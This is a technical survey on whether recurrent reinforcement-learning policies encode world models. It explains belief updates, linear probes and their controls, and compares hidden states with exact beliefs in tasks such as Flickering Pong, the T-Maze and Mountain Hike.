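# Do Recurrent Policies Learn World Models? Probing Hidden States for Quantities No Single Observation Contains

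## Partial observations, recurrent policies and probes

Pong is an early video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. A single frame shows where the ball and paddles are but not which way the ball is moving, which a player needs to know to be in the right place when it arrives. Two consecutive frames provide this information, since velocity is the change in position from one to the next. A neural network that receives one frame at a time can therefore anticipate the ball only if it retains information from earlier frames.

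In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) modified the Deep Q-Network, then a leading system for playing Atari games. They replaced one of its layers with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a layer that carries activations forward from each time step to the next, and gave the network one frame at a time instead of the last four. They tested it on "Flickering Pong", in which each frame went blank with probability one half, so the ball could vanish for several frames in a row. The network still played well. When they looked for the frame sequences that most strongly activated individual LSTM units, they found units that responded to the player missing the ball, to bounces off a paddle and to bounces off a wall.

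That is suggestive, but a few images that excite a unit show little about how accurately the memory as a whole tracks the ball. A more direct test is to train a small second model to predict the ball's velocity from the memory and measure its accuracy. Even if the predictions are almost perfect, whether the network has learned a "world model" depends on what the second model can do by itself and on what "world model" means.

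### Histories and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a program that acts in an environment so that the program collects more reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. At time step $t$ the environment is in a true state $s_t$, which in Pong includes the ball's velocity. The policy receives an observation $o_t$, which may omit much of the state, and picks an action $a_t$. The history at step $t$ consists of the observations $o_0, \dots, o_t$ and the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$. A quantity is history-dependent if several observations and actions determine it but the current observation alone does not.

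Histories grow with every step. A recurrent policy copes by keeping a vector of fixed length, its hidden state $h_t$, and choosing its action from that. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the update as

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The function $u$ is the same at every step, and training fixes its weights. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends on $h_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start, $h_t$ is a function of the whole history, though nothing obliges it to preserve any particular part. In an LSTM the hidden state comprises two vectors, the output $h$ and an internal "cell" vector $c$. (The older literature also uses "hidden state" for the part of the environment that the agent cannot see. Here the term always means the network's memory, and the environment has a true state.)

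Recurrent policies are widely used, but how they work is still poorly understood, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. Across a range of tasks and architectures, they found that the hidden state settles into stable cycles as the policy interacts with its environment. This finding describes how the hidden state changes over time but leaves open which facts about the environment one could read from it.

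### Beliefs

The most that anyone can extract from a history about the present is how probable each true state is. This probability distribution is the belief, $b(s) = p(s \mid \text{history})$. Nobody has to recompute it from the full record each time, because the old belief, the last action and the new observation suffice. The update has two steps. The first predicts, using the transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ takes the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$:

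$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The second corrects the prediction, weighting each state by the probability $O(o' \mid s')$ that it would produce the new observation $o'$, and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\,\bar b(s'')}.$$

As an example, a ball moves either left or right. At each step it keeps its direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses. Both directions are equally likely at first. A sensor reports the direction and is right 80% of the time. It reports "left" twice and then gives no reading for two steps, for reasons unrelated to the ball.

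| Step | Sensor | Probability of "left" after predicting | After correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | left | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 3 | no reading | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 | no reading | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At step 2, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, and the correction is 0.8 × 0.74 divided by (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26), which gives 0.92. The sensor reading is the same at steps 1 and 2, but the belief rises from 0.80 to 0.92, so the belief depends on history. At steps 3 and 4 there is no sensor reading to correct the prediction, and confidence falls because the ball may have turned round unseen.

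Kaelbling et al. (1998) give an example in which the observation never changes. An agent stands in a corridor of four squares, numbered from the west, and square 3 is the goal. The other three look alike, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of them. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares goes from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). After two identical observations, the agent can infer that it is probably in square 4, at the east end. Kaelbling et al. also explain why the belief should be a distribution rather than only the most likely state. An agent that is lost may do best to stop and look for a landmark,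 but a single best guess doesn't show how uncertain the agent is.

The belief update and the recurrent update both take an old summary, an action and an observation, a parallel that Lambrechts and colleagues draw. Since a belief keeps everything in the history that matters for acting well, it is a natural thing to look for in $h_t$. Computing a belief exactly requires $T$ and $O$, which the network is not given. If its hidden state tracks the belief anyway, training must have built the effect of $T$ and $O$ into $u$.

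### What a probe can read

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. A linear probe predicts a number $z$ as $\hat z = w \cdot h + b$, multiplying each activation in $h$ by a fixed weight, summing the results and adding a constant $b$ (not a belief). For categories, a further function turns several such sums into probabilities. Researchers fit the weights on some episodes and score the probe on others.

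Such a probe can read a quantity that varies steadily along some direction in activation space, or a category that a flat boundary separates from the rest. It misses much of the other information that activations can contain. If a memory holds two bits, for example, no weighted sum of them separates the cases where they agree from the cases where they differ, even though the bits determine the answer. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable with a lion, shown once as a hex dump and once as a picture. The dump contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to escape the lion.

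It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit the policy with a computation that the probe performs. Velocity is $x_t - x_{t-1}$, a weighted sum of the last two positions, so a linear probe could recover it perfectly from a memory that only stored those positions, by doing the subtraction itself.

### Four claims about a memory

"The network has the ball's velocity in its memory" can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength.

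The weakest claim is that the network stores past inputs. A probe supports this if it recovers, say, the ball's position five frames ago more accurately from $h_t$ than from $o_t$. Even a recurrent network with random weights may pass this test, which is one reason probing studies need controls.

The next claim is that the network estimates a hidden quantity. For this claim, no single past input can have contained the quantity, and there must be evidence that the network combined the inputs itself. The usual evidence is that a probe does better on $h_t$ than the same kind of probe on the raw recent observations and actions. Ordinary Pong is a poor test because of the subtraction problem. Flickering Pong is a better one because the last two visible frames may be any number of steps apart. Velocity is then a distance divided by a varying time, which a fixed weighted sum of the inputs will not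 produce.

A still stronger claim is that the network simulates internally, updating its estimate while no informative input arrives. To test this, an experimenter hides the ball and keeps reading the probe. The decoded position will freeze if the memory only retains the last estimate, but it will keep moving and stay close to the real ball if the network runs something like the prediction step above. The experimenter should use one probe the whole time the ball is hidden, because a new probe for each step could itself extrapolate from a stored position and velocity.

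The final claim is that the network uses the estimate to act. No probe score can establish this, however high, because the part of the network that picks actions may not use the activations that the probe reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method and proposes interventions as a remedy. In Pong, an experimenter would alter $h_t$ so that the probe's output changes from "rising" to "falling", change as little else as possible, and see whether the paddle moves to where a falling ball would land. The outcome is uncertain, since two experiments on language models that Belinkov describes gave different results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted activations in the direction indicated by a grammar probe, and the model got better at sentences that test grammatical agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties that probes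 could decode well, and found that the model's performance did not necessarily fall much.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. A network that keeps a running estimate may discard the inputs used to compute it, and a policy may act on a velocity estimate at every frame without ever updating that estimate in the absence of a new observation.

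### What "world model" means

Researchers disagree about how many of these claims must be true for a system to have a world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to differences between fields, as vision researchers judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers judge it by whether it improves task performance.

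For the inside of a neural network, the most careful definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, a camera turns it into input, and the network turns the input into motor commands by way of internal activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function of them, typically a linear one, gives the robot's place on a floor plan. In symbols, let $\alpha$ be the camera, $f_1$ the part of the network that produces the activations, $g$ the simple function and $\varphi$ the map from the room to the floor plan. The definition requires

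$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha,$$

at least to a good approximation.

On its own this lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would do the same job. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a theorem by Floris Takens implies that for a system with $n$ dimensions, $2n + 1$ successive one-number observations usually contain a faithful image of the entire dynamics. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function of the output yields it. In Pong, for example, if the policy moves its paddle up whenever the ball is rising, a probe for "rising" may just be detecting the coming action. A world model is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the world model predicts. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues (2017) trained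 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and fixing that neuron's value made the network write favourable or hostile text, depending on the value.

The first two conditions make the claim about estimation stricter, and the third is the claim about use. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out simulation, requiring only a representation of the present state and leaving the effects of actions to later work. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires a model of how observations arise from the hidden state and how actions change it. This stricter definition seems better for recurrent policies, because "model" suggests some ability to predict what happens next, and a decoded velocity describes only the present state. If a world model is a representation of the environment's state together with the rules by which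 it changes, then successful estimation provides evidence only of the first part, and evidence of the second requires something like a test with the input cut off.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) approaches the second half without probes. It relates how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance to how accurately one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, though randomness makes the recovered model worse. Both results concern what a capable agent must have learned. The 2025 paper does not aim to recover the model the agent uses to generate its actions, which is what the claim about use concerns.

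The training objective also matters. In model-based reinforcement learning, designers supply a model of the environment or train a dedicated module to predict what comes next, so they know where the model is. A network that must predict the next frame of Pong incurs an error whenever it misplaces the ball, so computing the ball's velocity directly reduces its error. A policy that learns from reward alone gets no such signal, and computing velocity helps it only if doing so wins more points. In 2001 Bakker trained an LSTM from reward alone to remember a cue seen at the start of a corridor for 50 steps, until it reached the junction where the cue mattered. He also applied this approach to balancing a pole without observing any velocities, with more mixed success. He saw a possible advantage over learning a full model, because such a network may work out the unseen parts of its environment only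 as far as doing so brings in reward.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that environments with different transition rules can have identical optimal policies, and even identical values for every state, so success at a task does not reveal which rules, if any, a network has learned. It hypothesizes that training on a rich enough set of goals removes this ambiguity for agents that learn such values. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) accepts weaker evidence for a world model. It reports one in an agent that learned the survival game Crafter from reward, on the grounds that the agent's forecast of future reward shifted when the experimenters changed one detail of the scene and held the rest fixed. This shows that the forecast is sensitive to that detail, but a network that had only learned which scenes tend to precede reward could pass the same test.

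## How to design a probe for a quantity that only the history determines

To test whether a recurrent policy combines information over time, an experimenter picks a quantity $q$ whose true value the simulator provides at every step, such as the ball's velocity, and checks that the current observation does not determine it. The experimenter then runs the trained policy, records $o_t$, $h_t$ and $q$ at each step, splits the episodes into training and test sets, and fits a probe on the first and scores it on the second. Finally, the experimenter compares that score with the scores of several controls. This comparison takes the most care, because a probe can score well for many reasons unrelated to a good memory.

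*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) follows most of this procedure in a very simple setting. The environment is a hidden finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few internal states as it receives symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment draws it at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the number of 1s is even when the episode ends. After the first step, a randomly drawn symbol alone reveals nothing about parity, so the agent has to keep track of parity from step to step.

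The policy's memory was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 128 units. Allchin recorded fresh episodes, trained a linear probe on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. Each episode went entirely into one set because steps from the same episode resemble each other. Suppose an object's mass stays fixed throughout an episode. If steps from that episode were in both sets, the probe could learn to link an incidental feature of $h_t$ that identifies the episode with the object's mass. It could then do well on the test set even if the network had never inferred the mass.

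Allchin compared the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common state. For policies trained on parity with A2C, a fairly weak learning algorithm, the probe beat this baseline by only 1 or 2 percentage points. With PPO, a stronger algorithm, the margin was 13 to 20 points. A GRU trained directly on the correct answers reached an accuracy of 1.00, about 46 points above the baseline. This shows that the architecture can represent parity, so the shortfall comes from what the policies learned from reward. Allchin also probed episodes of random play, because a policy that steers the automaton into a small set of states makes the state easier to guess, regardless of what its memory contains.

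### Information beyond the current observation

The target of the whole exercise is a conditional information:

$$I(q; h \mid o) = H(q \mid o) - H(q \mid o, h).$$

Here $H(q \mid o)$ is the uncertainty about $q$, in bits, that remains after seeing the current observation, and $H(q \mid o, h)$ is what remains after also seeing the hidden state. The difference is the information about $q$ that the hidden state adds. Suppose a ball has velocity −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and a single frame shows only its position, which is independent of velocity. Four equally likely values give 2 bits of uncertainty, and the frame removes none of it. If the hidden state reveals the ball's direction but not its speed, two equally likely values remain, which is 1 bit, so the hidden state adds 1 bit.

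Taken literally, this formula doesn't distinguish containing information from making it usable, so a network that worked out the velocity would score no higher than a recording of the frames. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. Computation can increase this usable information. The paper proves that when the predictors are linear probes with a fixed error variance, usable information equals the variance of the target times $R^2$, the share of that variance that the predictions account for. Always guessing the mean gives an $R^2$ of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1.

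Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended this to the conditional case in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation together and another on the baseline alone, then subtract the second score from the first. It is more common to train separate probes on $h$ and on $o$ and subtract their scores, but this can mislead. Suppose motion blur in each frame shows how fast the ball is moving but not which way, while the hidden state retains only the direction. Each supplies 1 bit, so the difference is zero even though the hidden state adds the bit that the frame lacks. In RoBERTa, a language model, subtracting separate scores had suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that the part of this information not already available from the input layer persisted much deeper.

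Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) used an even stricter test in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*. They probed the hidden states of recurrent policies for the co-state, which measures how much a small change in each variable of the environment would change the total future cost. They credited a hidden state only with information about the co-state that they could not predict linearly from the environment's true state, including the parts the policy could not see. Most of the networks they trained on reward alone failed this test on a stabilisation task, but nearly all passed once they added a training objective for the co-state.

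### A ball seen through noise

The ball example is more useful if each frame gives the ball's position with an error of variance 1. Suppose also that positions are spread so widely that a single position contains no information about velocity. The velocities −2, −1, 1 and 2 have variance 2.5. A probe on one frame can do no better than guess the mean velocity, so the observation baseline is $R^2 = 0$.

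With several frames, the best linear method fits a straight line through the readings and takes its slope, shrunk somewhat towards zero to allow for noise. For readings at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with mean $\bar t$, the error variance of the slope is

$$e = \frac{1}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad R^2 = \frac{2.5}{2.5 + e}.$$

| Frames | Error variance of the slope | Best linear $R^2$ |
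|---|---|---|
| 1 | no slope | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

Suppose a linear probe on the hidden state scores 0.75. The hidden state must then contain information from at least three frames, because even the best possible estimator scores only about 0.59 from two. This limit has to cover nonlinear estimators as well as linear ones, since the network might have computed something nonlinear from the two frames. Nonlinear estimators do slightly better here because the velocity takes only four values.

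The figure of 0.59 is the window ceiling for $k = 2$. Comparing a probe's score with it guards against mistaking a very short memory for a long one. The last two frames would be enough to produce a score of 0.5, even though that is well above a baseline of zero. Outside toy examples the ceiling has no formula, so the experimenter has to estimate it by training a strong predictor on the last $k$ observations and actions. If that predictor is too small or badly trained, the estimate comes out too low, and the hidden state seems to hold more of the earlier history than it does.

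A score of 0.75 still supports only the claim that the hidden state stores past readings. A linear probe could fit the line itself from five stored readings and reach 0.96, just as it could do the subtraction itself in ordinary Pong. To show that the policy estimates the quantity, the environment would need something like the missing frames of Flickering Pong.

### When one observation gives the answer away

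The observation baseline is zero by construction in the ball example, but it needs to be measured in a realistic environment, because a single observation can contain information about the quantity in ways that are easy to overlook.

For example, a humanoid robot's policy typically outputs a target angle for each joint, and a motor controller drives the joint towards that target. If a foot meets an obstacle, the joint stops short. The gap between the target and the measured angle, called the joint-tracking error, is roughly proportional to the torque on the joint. Many designers include the previous action in the observation, so the observation contains both the target and the measured angle. The policy can then detect contact without memory by subtracting one from the other.

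Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this signal in *Blind Dexterity*, and their walking experiment shows how much it contributes. The walking policies had no recurrent memory and saw one observation at a time. Alongside them, the researchers trained a separate network to estimate the robot's orientation and velocity from the same observation. Without the robot's inertial sensor, the network's mean squared error was 0.33 when the observation included the previous action and 0.41 when it did not. If someone probed a recurrent policy with these inputs for contact or orientation, $o_t$ alone would already provide some of the answer.

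The baseline should also include a nonlinear predictor. A network can compute a nonlinear function of the current observation and place the result in $h_t$, where a linear probe can easily decode it. A linear probe on $o_t$ would miss the same quantity, so the gap between the two probes would look like evidence of memory even though the network used only one frame. A strong predictor trained on $o_t$ alone, which is the window ceiling for $k = 1$, tests whether the current observation is enough to recover the quantity.

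Probes on language models have a similar problem with cues in the text. In 2026, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reported that probes for behaviours such as sycophancy became much less accurate once the researchers removed textual evidence of those behaviours. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test mostly responded to the format of the prompt.

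An experimenter who cannot remove a cue may be able to hold it constant. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, did this for what he calls "confusion" in a recurrent world model, a network trained to predict its inputs rather than to earn reward. The model counts as confused if its predictions have been poor for several steps in a row. A probe for confusion might detect only how poor the latest prediction was. Aadithiyan measures this as the divergence between what the model expected and what it then inferred from the observation. He therefore sorted states into ten bins by this divergence. Within each bin, he compared the 30% of states whose observations the model reconstructed best with the 30% it reconstructed worst. The two groups had almost the same average divergence, 22.9 and 23.9, but their reconstruction errors differed ninefold.

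On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the probe separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A discounted count of recent poor predictions accounted for 80% of the variance in the probe's output, against 52% for the latest divergence alone. This is good evidence that the output depended on earlier steps as well as the current one.

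On a pendulum task, the same test gave an average AUROC of 0.40, which is below chance. Aadithiyan attributes this to the use of reconstruction error as a stand-in for confusion. Within the bins, reconstruction error rose with the count of recent poor predictions on the cart task (a correlation of 0.39) but fell slightly on the pendulum (−0.12). This explanation fits less well on a third task, reaching for a target, where the correlation was also slightly negative (−0.09) but the probe stayed above chance. Matching removes one cue, but the result is hard to interpret unless the label that separates the groups directly measures the quantity of interest.

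### What an untrained network retains

A recurrent network mixes each input into its hidden state even if its weights are random. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) relates this to echo state networks, whose designers leave the recurrent weights random and train only a readout. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) compared a fully trained LSTM with one in which only the final linear layer had been trained, using both to predict students' answers from their earlier ones. On two versions of one dataset, the fully trained network reached AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, and the mostly random one reached 0.79 on both. *No Training Required* (2019) found, using standard probing tasks, that random recurrent networks also retain the order of the words in a sentence.

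Researchers on echo state networks measure this retention as memory capacity. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) defines it by training a linear readout for each delay $k$ to reproduce the input from $k$ steps ago, then summing the squared correlations between the readouts' outputs and the true inputs over all delays. When successive inputs are independent, the capacity cannot exceed the number of units. For a network of 128 units, that limit is far above the five readings that give $R^2 = 0.96$ in the ball example. An untrained network could therefore score higher than the trained network's 0.75, and the probe would then provide no evidence that training had improved the memory.

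A probing study needs an untrained network as a control. The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained policy and receive the histories that the trained policy generated. If it chose its own actions, it would visit different situations, and the two networks' probe scores would not be comparable.

A random network is a much harder control to beat over short delays than over long ones. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) set the hidden state of random LSTMs and GRUs to one, fed them zeros for 20 steps and found that the state decayed rapidly. With common initial weights, the gate that controls forgetting sits near 0.5, so the network loses about half of its remaining state at each step and keeps only about a thousandth after ten. Almost any useful trained memory will therefore beat a random network on a cue seen 50 steps ago. Such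 a result shows that training lengthened the memory, which is again a claim about storage.

When trained and random networks get similar probe scores, a different measure may separate them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. By this measure, trained and random language networks differed greatly, even though probes on the random ones had been surprisingly accurate.

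### Random labels

A flexible probe with enough data can also succeed by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags instead of the real parts of speech. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference of 26.0 points, which Hewitt and Liang call the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that it found more information in the representation.

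In a random-label control for a recurrent policy, the labels have to belong to something that recurs across episodes, such as a location or a time step. A random label for each episode would be useless, because when the data is split by episode, the probe can't learn the test episodes' labels from the training set. Time is an especially common confounder. For example, a probe for whether a robot has found the door could do fairly well from the elapsed time alone, since the robot is more likely to have found it as the episode goes on.

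*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where the quantity of interest varies with position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how the labels depend on position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The equivalent control for a recurrent policy shuffles the labels among states from the same time step. For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the target values and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real probe's error to the control probe's error.

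*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies a weakness in control tasks, which rest on the assumption that any success on random labels comes from the probe and not the representation. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes its random tag easy to learn. The paper's probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective method tested, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. Similarly, a hidden state that encodes an agent's exact location would make random location labels easy to learn. Control tasks are therefore more useful for choosing between probes on the same hidden state than for judging what the hidden state contains.

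### How much history the policy uses

A probe can pass all these controls even if the information it decodes has no effect on the policy's actions. Before testing whether a particular quantity affects those actions, an experimenter can measure how much of the history affects them at all.

The direct method is to truncate the history. At every step the experimenter rebuilds the hidden state from only the last $m$ observations and finds out how long the window must be before the policy performs well, as researchers have also done with agents that navigate without sight. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, combine truncation with a measure based on derivatives. For a window of $T$ steps, let $J_{s,t}$ be the matrix of derivatives of the policy's output at step $s$ with respect to the observation at an earlier step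 $t$. The weight $w_t$ of an observation is the average size of $J_{s,t}$ over all later steps $s$ in the window. Temporal Range is the weighted average lag:

$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T - t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

If only the final output depends on the past, and only on the observation $k$ steps earlier, the result is exactly $k$.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent policy, a GRU, an LSTM and two newer designs called LEM and LinOSS. They write in their abstract that Temporal Range "remains small in fully observed control", but their results in CartPole were mixed. In this task the policy must balance a pole, and the current observation is nearly sufficient. The GRU's range was 1.9 steps, while the others' were between 9.6 and 12.4. They interpret the larger values as real but unnecessary reliance on old observations. The truncation results don't support this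 interpretation for the LSTM, which had a range of 9.6 but got its best score with a window of one observation.

The Copy tasks allow a stricter check, because the policy has to output the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago.

| Steps back ($k$) | Temporal Range of the four policies | Formula's value for a perfect policy | Best window in the truncation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4–12.3 | 7.7 | 2–4 |
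| 3 | 7.9–17.3 | 11.5 | 4–16 |
| 5 | 10.5–17.3 | 13.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 12.2–16.7 | 18.4 | 16 |

The third column applies the published formula to a policy that copies perfectly at every step, with $T = 32$, the value in the paper's list of settings. The formula doesn't return $k$ for this policy because it measures each observation's lag to the end of the window rather than to the output it influenced. With $k = 1$, every observation affects only the next output, but one from 20 steps before the end still enters the average with a lag of 20. The claimed match with $k$ holds only when earlier outputs don't depend on the past. Much of the gap between the measured ranges and the true lags may therefore come from the measure, and the policies' imperfect performance on these tasks adds to it. Temporal Range tends to rise with the memory a task requires, so it can help compare tasks, but its values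 aren't reliable as a number of steps.

Truncation did much better. The tested windows were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 observations long, and copying from $k$ steps back requires $k + 1$ observations. The best window was long enough in all 16 combinations of policy and lag, and in 12 of them it was the shortest tested window that met this requirement.

Truncation also makes the policy act from a memory freshly rebuilt in the middle of an episode, which never happens during training. This can improve performance. On a noisy version of CartPole with part of the state hidden, larger LEM policies scored 0.47 on a normalised scale with their full running memory and 0.95 when the researchers rebuilt it from a short window. Removing information can't explain an improvement of that size. The hidden state may drift over a long episode, and rebuilding it may correct the drift.

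A truncation test also suggests which window ceiling to compute. If a policy performs as well with the last $m$ observations as with all of them, the relevant ceiling is the one for $k = m$, which measures how accurately those observations determine the quantity. A probe score above this ceiling would mean that the memory contains information about the quantity that the policy does not need for the task. A score below it is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the information or the probe may be unable to read it.

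## Hidden states compared with exact beliefs in small tasks

In most environments, an experimenter can only estimate how much the history reveals about a hidden quantity. In a task with a few dozen states and known rules, a short program can apply the belief update to any history and compute the exact probability of every state. These probabilities can serve as the target of a probe. They also limit how well any probe can predict the environment's true state, because no function of the policy's hidden state can, on average, predict it better than the belief does.

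### Why the belief is enough to act on

Let $Q(\eta, a)$ be the most future reward that an agent can expect after history $\eta$ if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards discounted. Lambrechts and colleagues start from a standard result about this "Q-function":

$$Q(\eta, a) = \tilde Q(b_\eta, a),$$

where $b_\eta$ is the belief after history $\eta$. The history matters only through the belief. To see why, take two different histories that lead to the same belief. Any action has the same chance of producing each reward and each next observation after either of them, since rewards and observations depend on the true state, and each state is equally probable in the two cases. The belief update uses only the old belief, the action and the new observation, so the two beliefs stay equal at the next step, and the argument repeats. Every plan has the same expected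 reward after either history, and an agent gains nothing by telling them apart.

This makes it plausible that training would produce the belief, but a network can earn full reward while keeping much less information. Among other tasks, Lambrechts and colleagues used Bakker's corridor, the T-Maze, where a cue at the start shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction. The corridor squares all look alike, but the junction looks different. An agent can find the treasure every time by walking until it sees the junction and then turning the way the cue indicated, which requires one bit of memory. The belief also covers the agent's position. A corridor of length 50 has 51 squares and two possible treasure locations, which gives 102 states, so identifying the state takes $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits.

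In Leeftink and colleagues' theory, the hidden state holds only the part of the belief that the optimal action depends on. A network can also keep more than the belief, such as the order of past observations when that order no longer matters. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained networks encode the belief.

### Information about the belief during training

Lambrechts and colleagues trained networks with the recurrent Q-learning algorithm that Hausknecht and Stone had applied to Atari games. The networks learned to estimate the Q-function, and the policy took the action with the highest estimate. The treasure is worth 4 points, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.98, so it is worth $4 \times 0.98^{50} = 1.46$ at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction. Accurate estimates therefore have to change from square to square, even though the best action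 does not. This training favors networks that track their position, which training only to choose actions would not do.

They compared five recurrent architectures. Besides the LSTM and GRU, they used the MGU, which is a simplified GRU, and two "bistable" cells designed for long-lasting memory, the BRC and nBRC. They trained each one four times on each of several tasks:

- In the T-Maze, they used corridors of length 50 and 100, plus a stochastic version of length 50 in which 30% of moves went in a random direction.
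- In Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a peak on a two-dimensional map. It sees only a noisy reading of its altitude, and its steps are noisy too. In the "Varying" version, it also starts out facing one of four directions without seeing which.

The T-Maze beliefs are exact. Mountain Hike has a continuum of positions, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated its beliefs with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of guessed positions. After each action, the filter moves every guess by that action plus random noise, then weights each guess by how well it explains the new altitude reading. It then draws the next set from these guesses in proportion to their weights.

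To compare beliefs with hidden states, they estimated mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Their estimator is a separate neural network that assigns a score $S(h, b)$ to a hidden state and a belief. It sees real pairs, and also mismatched pairs made by shuffling the beliefs. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[S(h,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{S(h,b)}\right].$$

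No scoring function can make this expression larger than the true mutual information, so the highest value found in training is a lower bound. However, the published procedure estimates the expectations by averaging over the same 10,000 samples that trained the scoring network, so overfitting could make the result too high. In the deterministic T-Maze, the estimates can be checked against the entropy of the belief, which the mutual information cannot exceed. For the best policies, the estimates reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits at length 50 and about 7.0 of 7.66 at length 100.

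In every environment, the estimates rose as the networks learned, and networks with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward.

| Environment | Linear correlation with reward, all cells | Range over the five cells | Rank correlation, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36–0.69 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.64 |
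| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43–0.74 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.30–0.67 | 0.62 |

These correlations pool measurements taken throughout training, so any two quantities that increase with practice will correlate, whether or not one helps the other. Comparing architectures at the same stage of training is more informative. In the T-Maze of length 50, the LSTM struggled to earn a high reward and had much less information about the belief than the other architectures. At length 100, the MGU overtook the BRC in both reward and information about the belief after about 2,000 episodes.

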